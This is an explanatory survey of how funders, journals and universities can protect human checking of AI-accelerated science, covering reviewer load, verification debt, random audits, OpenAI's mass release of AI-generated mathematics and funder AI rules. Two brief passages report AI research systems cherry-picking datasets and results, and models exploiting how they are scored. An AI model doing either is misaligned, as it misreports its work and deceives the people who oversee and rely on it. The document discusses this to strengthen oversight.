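# Institutional safeguards for keeping humans able to check AI-accelerated science

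## What human checking of science consists of, and why institutions are asked to protect it

Human checking of science is the work people do to find out whether someone else's scientific result is right. It includes reviewing manuscripts, rerunning analyses, repeating experiments, reading proofs line by line and examining entries in scientific databases. Writing a credible paper used to take months and reading one critically took hours or days, so a modest amount of checking could roughly keep pace with output. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have cut the time it takes to produce a paper, an analysis or a proof much more than the time a person needs to judge one. There are therefore a growing number of proposals for funders, journals, databases, universities and professional societies to protect people's ability to check.

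### How people check a claim today

In peer review, a journal or conference asks specialists whether a manuscript's methods and reasoning support its conclusions. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, describe the sequence at the management journal Organization Science. A managing editor checks for plagiarism and other obvious faults, a deputy editor decides whether the paper merits further attention, and a senior editor decides whether to send it to reviewers. These editors and reviewers are volunteers, so in practice universities pay for their time through salaries. Reviewers ordinarily judge the manuscript alone, and they seldom rerun its code and almost never repeat its experiments.

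Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. A doctoral student or a rival group may do it, and a few journals employ a data editor to do it. Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. It can cost as much as the original study, so a research funder usually has to pay, and funders have mostly preferred to support work on new questions. A result that can be reproduced may still fail to replicate, because the arithmetic can be right even if the effect was a fluke of one sample.

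Mathematicians check a proof by reading it. The ideal is a human-surveyable derivation, an argument that a trained person can follow step by step. Unpaid referees do most of this reading, and a dense proof can take them days, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). The alternative is a machine-checkable certificate, a formal proof that a program can confirm without anyone understanding it.

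In scientific databases, curators, who are usually salaried specialists, examine the evidence before recording, say, what a protein does. This produces a curated record. Software can fill in the same field without anyone looking at the individual case, which produces a machine-generated record. Public funders and host institutes pay for most curation, often through grants that last only a few years.

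### The parts of verification capacity

Human verification capacity consists of the people, skills, time, records and access that let humans judge for themselves whether a scientific result is right. These parts are poor substitutes for one another, so adding experts does not make it possible to reproduce an analysis if nobody will release its data.

Checking science requires, first of all, people whose training matches the claim. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, note that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. Experts also need to keep practicing, since they may lose the ability to check claims if they stop.

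The second part is those people's time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the work of checking into finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, judging whether the method suits the question, and keeping track of the limitations. Ma separates validity (whether the claims hold) from novelty and significance. A specialist can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract and a figure, but checking validity takes most of the time.

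The number of hours a check takes depends on how readable the records are. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, catalogued what the makers of 24 automated research systems had released. They found that 83% of the systems came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a checker needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small and mostly from computing, where sharing is easiest.

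Checking is also limited, often severely, by access to data and instruments. Repeating a particle collider experiment, for example, requires a collider. The last constraint is incentives. Hiring and promotion committees count papers, but few count careful reviews or replications, so a researcher who spends a month checking someone else's work is usually at a disadvantage in their career.

### Why cheap generation changes the balance

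Producing a plausible paper once took enough effort to keep out much careless work before any reviewer saw it. Ma's central argument is that AI has weakened this filter without reducing the effort of checking by as much. One person can now generate a hundred manuscripts in a single run, but someone has to check them one at a time, and each further reader who wants to be sure has to repeat much of that work.

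*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a public deployment in which an automated system called FARS produced 166 complete papers on machine-learning topics. Of these, 140 received a total of 282 structured reviews. The mean score was 3.17 on a scale modelled on that of a leading AI conference, and 11.4% of the reviewed papers, about 16, averaged at least six. That is roughly 18 reviews for each paper that reached six.

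If a field puts forward 100 claims a month and checks 80, its verification backlog, the stock of claims put forward but not yet checked, grows by 20 × 12 = 240 claims a year. If output doubles to 200 claims a month while checking stays at 80, the backlog grows by 120 × 12 = 1,440 claims a year. Doubling output makes the backlog grow six times as fast because all the additional claims go unchecked.

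Faster checking helps, but less than one might hope. If new tools let the same people check 160 claims a month, the backlog still grows by 480 a year, twice the old rate. To bring that growth back down to 240 a year, the field would have to check 180 claims a month, 2.25 times as many as before. These numbers are invented, and they treat all claims as equally worth checking. In practice some claims matter more than others, and choosing which to check also takes work.

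Celik and Al-Hashimi use a narrower concept, "verification debt". They argue that an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and that the debt begins when someone bases a further claim or a decision on it before anyone has checked it. Their example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, while mathematicians were still working through that long manuscript, the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. These were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

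For some claims, machines should do the checking too. When someone writes a proof as code for a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks it, and this step takes no more human attention for the ten-thousandth proof than for the first. A person must still make sure that the code states the intended theorem. Ding and colleagues rank the kinds of scientific check, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and human judgment near the bottom, just above weak signals and a model's own assessment. By that ranking, replacing a human referee with a kernel is an improvement.

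Much of science has no such program. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms from which a program could derive results. A second AI model can still read the paper, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence in scientific research*, cite Song and others (2025), who found correlations above 0.8 between the errors of leading models from four providers in chemistry and physics. Ma adds that automated tools still miss most of the serious errors in manuscripts, though that finding may soon be out of date as models improve. Ma's other reason for doubt seems more likely to hold. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, will use whatever generator gets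 past the filters, however reliable the best systems become.

### Submissions and reviewer load since 2023

AI-assisted writing is now common in scientific papers. Liang, Manning, Zou and colleagues (2025) analyzed shifts in word frequency across 1,121,912 preprints and published papers. They estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics and in the Nature portfolio of journals.

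It is harder to establish whether AI also makes researchers more productive. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a detector of AI-written text on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract it flagged, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law).

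Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in dating an author's adoption of AI by their first flagged paper. If the detector flags any one paper with probability *p*, an author who posts *n* papers in a month gets at least one flag with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.15, that is 15% for one paper and 48% for four. Authors are therefore more likely to be counted as adopting AI in busy months. The month before adoption has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a quiet one. Comparing later output with that month shows a rise even if AI has no effect. Renault and colleagues reran the arXiv analysis and got an average rise of about 43%. When they instead flagged papers for containing ordinary words such as "data" or "find", they got about 45%.

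In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the artifact is real but argue that it accounts for only part of the rise. Authors whom the detector had flagged in 2023 had 17% to 25% higher output in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on data from before ChatGPT gave roughly zero. This comparison has no control group, so general growth in publishing may account for some of the increase. A deliberately conservative design with controls gave an increase of about 7%. The association is therefore probably real but much smaller than first reported. Neither side claims to have shown causation, and all the data predate the current generation of models.

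Submission counts can be compared over time without knowing when each author began using AI. Gartenberg and colleagues, who sit on Organization Science's AI task force, examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two preceding years. Nearly all the growth came from manuscripts that a commercial detector flagged as containing AI-written text. Editors rejected 69.6% of the most heavily AI-written papers without review, compared with 43.7% of those with little or no AI text.

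The burden therefore fell mainly on editors. Of the 2,475 manuscripts that went out to reviewers after ChatGPT's release, 144 (about 6%) were in the most heavily AI-written group. When the task force compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the decision, which suggests that part of the quality gap is due to who uses AI heavily. Thiel (2026) reads the findings more hopefully in *Think differently*, arguing that AI is not the root of every problem in academic publishing and could remove some old barriers.

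Growth has been far steeper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Knight (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, estimates that annual growth rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% after it. For the 2027 conference, *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) analysed a sample of 40,559 papers. At three reviews each, that is more than 120,000 reviews.

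Starting in 2025, ICLR required every submission to have an author registered to review. Such a rule makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers, but it doesn't make those reviewers experienced. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that reviews had become shorter since a peak in 2022 and that reviewers reported less confidence in their own judgments. The cause is unclear, because the new rule and a trial of AI feedback to reviewers overlapped with the growth in submissions. Second and third reviews may also add less than they used to, since *Twice-Told Critiques* found that the overlap in criticisms between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. At Organization Science, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*.

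Some of the problems that get through are easy to detect. Fabricated references are among the easiest, because a checker only has to confirm that the reference exists. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed, the main biomedical literature database, which found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

### Who can act, and with what

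A researcher who uses AI to write more papers gets the credit for them, while editors, reviewers and later readers do most of the work of checking them. Castellacci and colleagues describe this as a gap between private and social returns. Individual restraint is unlikely to close the gap, but several kinds of institution have ways to influence it.

| Institution | Lever |
|---|---|
| Funders | Conditions on grants; money for replication, curation and training |
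| Journals and conferences | What they take in for review, what evidence they demand with it, and who reviews |
| Preprint servers and databases | What they admit, and how they label it |
| Universities | Criteria for hiring and promotion; doctoral training; paid time for checking |
| Professional societies and academies | Common standards for a field; a place to agree on them |

Some institutions have begun to act. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026, in Issues in Science and Technology) calls for scientific societies and national academies to convene the discussion and for federal funders to pay for evidence. It argues that the effort needs coordination but not a single body in charge.

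The case for coordination is strongest where one institution creates work that another has to do. Gartenberg and colleagues compared business schools that had shifted their publishing towards a ranked list of journals after the list launched in 2005 with matched schools that had not. After ChatGPT's release, AI-written submissions rose more at the schools that had followed the list. The task force says this measure is a noisy proxy for incentives. Still, a journal can reject these manuscripts, but it can't change the promotion rules that reward people for submitting them by doing so.

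## Deciding which results people must be able to check

No institution has enough expert time to check everything, so institutions have to choose which results people will check. Submissions to arXiv reached 284,486 in 2025, and the first nine months of 2026 ran 30% ahead of the same months a year earlier, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Before they choose, institutions also face the objection that machines may soon check better than people do, so human checking is not worth protecting.

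### The dispute over human checking

The objection is based on how much human reviewers miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems from that journal, one of the most selective in mathematics, into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then ran several AI audits, which found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

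*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar result for OSVerify, an AI proof checker. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and the company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, though the papers' main conclusions still held after revision. These case studies show what kinds of mistakes such a tool can catch, but not how often it catches them.

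In both examples, people still had to judge what the machine had flagged. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of its authors reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and found 26 genuine. In the other three, the judge had faulted a proof for omitting a case that the theorem did not require. *K2-Horizon* reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos. But sorting through 29 flags is much less work than reading hundreds of proofs, and models may get better at the sorting. Their mistakes are a reason to keep some experts involved, but a fairly weak reason to have them read everything.

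A better argument for human checking is that people probably make different mistakes from AI systems. One mathematician obtained an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with three AI systems from two companies found no error in an early draft, but another AI system, OSVerify, then found one. If each round had independently had an even chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. So either the rounds shared a blind spot or each was very unlikely to find this kind of error, and the twelve clean reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed. But OSVerify ran on a model from one of the same two companies, so the case supports using checkers that differ from one another, including human checkers to the extent that people differ most.

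Mo (2026) argues more generally, in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, that if AI-generated science can't be trusted without a check, neither can an AI-generated check, and that this regress ends only at human judgment. One reply is that human judgment has no special standing and that any checker earns trust through its record on cases where the answer is known, so an institution could test both human and automated checkers and use the better one. That seems right for ordinary errors, but people are still needed to establish the known answers. Mo also warns that automated checks may systematically miss some failures, such as a model that has learned to exploit the way it is scored. A checker's good record on ordinary errors would not show whether it misses these failures.

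Another argument concerns accountability. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, hold that people must stay involved even if AI becomes much better at verification, because people and institutions have to answer for what enters the scientific record. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, states the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A critic can answer that responsibility does not require understanding. A company could take responsibility for a proof that none of its staff had read, as a manufacturer does for a product, and lose reputation if the proof failed. This answer is fairly convincing as far as correctness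 is concerned.

A proof assistant works less well when someone wants to contest a result. A reader can ask a human author why a step holds, but Mo points out that an AI agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached the result. Readers can also object to things the proof assistant wasn't built to check. Experts who closely read a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. A proof assistant would pass such a paper if its logic were sound, because it doesn't check who had an idea first.

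People also need to build on results. They can use a theorem knowing only its statement, but they need to understand the method behind it to adapt it. AI systems might do the adapting instead, which may satisfy someone who only wants a drug that works. It doesn't satisfy most mathematicians, since for many of them understanding is the purpose of the work. This argument is therefore stronger in some fields than in others.

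The last argument against human checking is that it causes delay. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It is withholding the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, and until then nobody else can use it or look for errors. But this delay comes from requiring a check before release. A journal or database could release results labelled as unchecked and require a human check only before someone relies on them, for example in a clinical trial.

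On balance, ensuring correctness is a weak reason for people to check results when a good automatic check exists, and it will probably get weaker. Human checking also helps people contest results and build on them, which is a stronger reason but applies mainly to results that people will dispute or use. This favours maintaining people's ability to check results and using it selectively.

### Two schemes for allocating expert time

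Mo proposes three tiers of review. Every result goes through automated checks of format, consistency and basic statistics. People then inspect a random sample, plus whatever the automated checks flagged. High-stakes claims get a full human review.

Mo combines the tiers with checkpoints, where an AI research agent must stop until a person has looked at its work. The agent reaches a checkpoint when it moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence drops below a set level, when it has used a set amount of computing time, or when its outputs depart from the expected pattern. Agents with a long record of verified work in a field get lighter oversight. Full review should cover the logs as well as the paper. Mo cites Luo and others (2025), who found that automated research systems sometimes chose favourable datasets or selected results after the fact, and that neither practice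 could be reliably detected from the finished papers alone.

The confidence trigger is probably the weakest part of the scheme. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found an error in one attempt the company had been confident about. Mo also concedes that tiers can create bureaucratic bottlenecks, and that heavy documentation could concentrate AI-assisted science in wealthy institutions.

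Zong and Zhang would allocate checking effort claim by claim, because one paper may contain both a routine calculation and a doubtful theorem. Their proposed Community Verification Layer is a shared system in which researchers record the checks they already make while reading, teaching or reusing work. Each record names the claim, the version and the depth of the check on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 0 is a note on relevance, level 2 is a check of a single step or citation, level 5 is reproduction, level 6 is replication and level 7 is successful use in later work. The levels are meant to stop many shallow endorsements from outweighing one detailed audit. Contributors give their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, which limits herding.

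The system then ranks possible checks by a score:

priority ∝ (fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain) ÷ expected cost

Fit is how competent the checker is to do the task. Value is how much depends on whether the claim is true. Independence is lower if the checker shares a laboratory, model or code with the authors. Marginal gain is how much a check of that depth would add to those already done.

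Suppose one reviewer could check either of two claims, and fit and independence are the same for both. The first is a famous theorem that already has a formal proof. It has uncertainty 0.1, value 10, neglectedness 0.2 and marginal gain 0.5, and would take 40 hours to check, so it scores 0.0025. The second is a lemma that nobody has checked and that several later papers use. It has uncertainty 0.5, value 4, neglectedness 1 and marginal gain 0.5, and would take 10 hours to check, so it scores 0.1. The lemma scores forty times as high even though the theorem matters more. These numbers are invented, and Zong and Zhang present the formula as a starting point for pilots to test.

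Because the factors are multiplied, a claim scores close to zero if everyone is wrongly certain of it, and nobody checks it. Random sampling can still select such a claim, so the two schemes work better together than either alone.

### Four criteria and how people can game them

Both schemes rely on someone judging how much a claim matters, mainly by four criteria. Authors can manipulate each criterion to make a claim seem less important if they see a human check as an obstacle, or more important if they see it as a free service.

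The first consideration is what could happen if the claim is wrong. An error in a drug dose can injure patients, while an error in an obscure classification may set a few people back a few weeks. Authors can play down a result in the paper to avoid scrutiny and promote it elsewhere, or exaggerate its importance to get experts' attention. So it helps to judge the consequences by who proposes to act on the result, and to reassess them when a new use appears.

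The more novel a result is, the higher its priority for checking, because less earlier work supports it. But authors can present a radical step as a routine extension, or call a problem untouched when others have made progress on it. A specialist can often recognize this quickly, but someone has to consult one first.

The third criterion is how much later work depends on the claim. Citation counts are a convenient proxy, but they are easy to inflate because a paper mill can generate a hundred papers that cite one another. A better measure would count only the works whose conclusions would fail if the claim were false. Someone would have to read the later works to identify these. Every new claim would also have a count of zero, so the institution would have to estimate how much future work will depend on it.

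The last consideration is whether an easy independent check exists. If a program can confirm a result, people can spend their time elsewhere. The obvious way to game this is to supply a check of something easier than the stated claim, but such mismatches also happen by accident. FormalConjectures, a public collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, held 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not match their intended meaning. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. Someone should therefore confirm what a machine-checkable certificate covers before moving a claim down the list.

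Institutions can make gaming harder by not letting authors score their own work. They can also pick some items at random after submission, so that no author can be sure of avoiding selection.

### What a random audit can detect

If a fraction *p* of items is wrong and an auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong item is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of items are wrong and the auditor examines 59, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

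| Share of items that are wrong | Chance that 59 audits meet at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The size of the collection hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 59 audits provide about as much information about 10,000 results as about a million. Confirming a very low error rate takes many more audits than detecting a high one.

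The formula holds only if auditors recognize every error they meet. If they catch only half, a 5% error rate is effectively 2.5%, the chance of catching at least one error falls to 78%, and they need to check 119 items to bring it back to 95%.

If a sample of 59 items contains no errors, that is evidence that fewer than about 5% of the collection is wrong, which in a collection of 10,000 still allows nearly 500 errors. Finding one error also does not identify the others. Mo imagines a laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 compounds, 1% of which exploit quirks in the dataset. An audit might find one of those 100 compounds without revealing the other 99. Sampling also gives a fatal error in an important result the same weight as one in a trivial result, and it provides no evidence about what the next model will produce.

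### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model to the code-sharing site GitHub. Celik and Al-Hashimi use them to illustrate verification debt. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and warned that some results without a formal proof could contain errors.

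Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

OpenAI made its first corrections within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts. On 7 October it withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*). The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). It keeps earlier versions public.

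Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody has said how many of the others a competent person has read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the part of the release without Lean proofs. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) extracts reusable techniques from 38 of the families but expressly does not certify the proofs. The advisory group did not certify them either. OpenAI consulted it on how to release the work, which Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) distinguishes from an endorsement.

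Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Suppose the model solved 360 of 4,000 problems, and the company's review mistakenly passed 1% of the other 3,640 attempts. The release would then contain about 36 wrong proofs alongside the 360 right ones, so 9% of it would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 360 problems in only 1,000 attempts, the figure would be under 2%. These rates are invented, but they show why outsiders need to see the failures to judge how much to trust the published proofs.

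Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the release itself, calling over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

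A random audit would be feasible, though none of these accounts mentions one. Experts could first confirm that each Lean proof matches the claim it accompanies, then pick 59 of the roughly 216 remaining main results at random and read their proofs. If 5% of the 216 were wrong, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one wrong result, slightly more than the formula gives because the pool is small. At three days per proof, reading the sample would take 177 days of expert time, compared with 648 days for all of them.

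Checking should start with the manuscripts that others depend on, and the random audit should come later. Starting there would have put the faulty construction near the top of the list. A random draw of 59 from the original 722 manuscripts would have had only about a 23% chance of including any of the three that OpenAI withdrew.

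## Setting rules for AI in grant applications and grant review

The specialists who review grant applications also check results, so reviewing weak applications leaves them less time to check papers. Funders also act earlier than journals, because they help decide how much new work there will be to check. A funder worried about AI has five main options. It can cap the number of applications per person, refuse applications that AI has written, require applicants to disclose their use of AI, bar reviewers from using it, or permit AI under certain conditions. Most funders combine several of these.

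### The rule at the US National Institutes of Health

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project (NIH 2025, notice NOT-OD-25-132). It cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The limit took effect with the deadline of 25 September 2025 and covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions.

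How easily people can get round the cap depends on how NIH counts applications. Wake Forest CTSI, a medical research institute, relays NIH's answers to common questions in its *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). An application counts towards the year in which an NIH advisory council is due to consider it, which may be later than the year the applicant submits it. An application with several principal investigators counts against each of them, but not against co-investigators, mentors or other senior staff. An application still counts if the applicant withdraws it after peer review. The exemptions include training, education and conference grants.

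These rules leave gaps. Seven colleagues could submit 42 applications a year between them if each led six and joined the others' as a co-investigator. The changeover between years is another gap. According to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, which the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wrote for its own staff, the 2026 quota ended with the 7 May 2026 deadline and the 2027 quota began with the 25 May deadline. Someone who had not yet used any of their 2026 quota could have submitted twelve applications within three weeks.

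The cap also affects few people. In 2024 only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). As a hypothetical example, if that 1.3% submitted ten applications each and everyone else submitted two, 1,000 applicants would submit 2,104 applications. The cap would remove 52 of these, or about 2.5%, and a 3% increase in applications from everyone else would cancel that reduction. The cap can therefore stop one person from submitting 40 applications, but it does very little if AI leads most researchers to submit slightly more.

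NIH also refuses to consider applications if AI has "substantially developed" them or any of their sections. Applicants may still use AI for limited purposes, such as reducing administrative work, but the notice sets no threshold for "substantially". An investigator who gives a chatbot her own hypothesis and asks it to draft the background section might break the rule even though the idea is hers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hypothesis and then writes every word himself would probably escape detection, although NIH justifies the rule by the need for original ideas.

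If NIH detects AI after it has made an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct inquiries in health research. It can at the same time disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant, so an investigator could lose funding before anyone has established misconduct. Some universities add their own safeguards. UCSF, for example, requires principal investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it.

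The rule was still in force in June 2026, when UCSF last updated its guidance. That month, NIH proposed a separate limit on how many research project grants one person can lead at once, in its *Request for Information* (2026). NIH received nearly 3,300 responses, according to its *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). The limit is mainly meant to spread money among more researchers, but it might also reduce applications if people who had reached it stopped applying.

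### How other funders treat AI use

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science outside medicine, has no comparable ban on AI-written proposals. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to describe how they used AI and holds them responsible for accuracy. In December 2025 the agency extended its definition of research misconduct to cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, including by reviewers (*Policy Notice*, 2025).

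British funders allow more use of AI. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which seven British organisations revised in June 2026, allows applicants to use AI even to generate ideas and hypotheses, but not to generate an application, or a section of one, without human involvement. The seven include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, and Wellcome, a large charitable foundation. Their detailed policies are in UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* and Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*.

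| Funder | Use by applicants | Disclosure | Reviewers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Limited help only; no substantially AI-developed applications or sections | The 2025 notice asks for none | May not use AI for their critiques | Refuses the application; after an award, can refer the case to misconduct investigators and suspend or end the grant |
| NSF | Allowed; applicants answer for accuracy and authenticity | Encouraged | May not upload proposals to tools that NSF has not approved | Treats fabrication, falsification or plagiarism with AI as misconduct, and uploads by reviewers as a breach of confidentiality |
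| UKRI | Allowed, but not for whole applications or sections without human involvement, and not in interviews | Expected for substantive use; unnecessary for translation or polishing | May use AI only to polish the language of a review, without entering any of the application | If it upholds an allegation of misconduct, can reject applications, bar the person from applying and end funding |
| Wellcome | Allowed, but not for whole applications or sections without human involvement | Required for substantive use; unnecessary for translation or polishing | May not enter applications; may use AI for side tasks such as finding earlier research | Investigates concerns about misuse |

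The Australian Research Council takes a position close to the British one. Under its policy, which took effect on 28 April 2026, applicants may use AI as a support tool but remain responsible for authorship and intellectual content.

Disclosure works only if applicants are not penalized for honesty. UKRI and Wellcome both promise that what applicants declare will not affect the assessment, and UKRI forbids its assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. But under NIH's rule, an applicant who admitted to substantial use would disqualify the application. The British approach should therefore give funders a better picture of how applicants use AI. It does not reduce the number of applications, though, because a declaration takes only a minute to write.

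Most restrictions on reviewers exist mainly to protect confidentiality. NSF considers anything a reviewer enters into an outside AI tool to have entered the public domain, so an applicant could lose control of an unpublished idea. A secure tool would solve that problem, and NSF's wording doesn't rule one out. UKRI also wants the assessor's own judgment, which a secure tool would not ensure. Funders depend on reviewers' honesty, since a reviewer can paste a proposal into a chatbot at home without anyone knowing. Grant reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't easily measure whether the bans have kept AI use below the level at journals such as Organization Science.

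### What has happened to application numbers

Applications to NIH have risen since the cap took effect. The advisory council of May 2026, the second to which the cap applied, had a record 33,640 applications, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). By September NIH had more than 35,000 under review for the council of January 2027, with deadlines for small business grants still to come. NIH does not give a cause for the rise. The cap may have limited the rise, but not by much, because it affects so few applicants.

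As a result, experts now discuss a smaller share of the applications. Review panels normally discuss about half, but NIH has told most of them to discuss only 30% to 35%. For 35,000 applications, that means roughly 10,500 to 12,250 discussions instead of 17,500. NIH introduced this limit after a lapse in government funding in late 2025 forced it to miss many review meetings, and has kept it because of the volume of applications. Each application still gets written critiques from three reviewers, or more than 105,000 critiques for the round.

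Applications to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of projects that researchers propose themselves, have risen much more steeply. Its latest call for Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications, 60.4% more than the year before (The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*). Over the same period, the budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, enough for about 373 grants, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*. The success rate would fall from nearly 9% to under 5%.

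It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. For the same call, the ERC opened the scheme to anyone within ten years of a doctorate, up from a window of two to seven years. That doubled the number of eligible years and could account for the whole increase. But the change did not affect Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, and applications for those rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. Mari Moora, a former member of an ERC panel, told ERR News that she thought AI was a major factor and put the share of AI-generated text at 60%. She judged this from how uninteresting and unoriginal the material was, so she may have counted some bad human writing as AI-generated.

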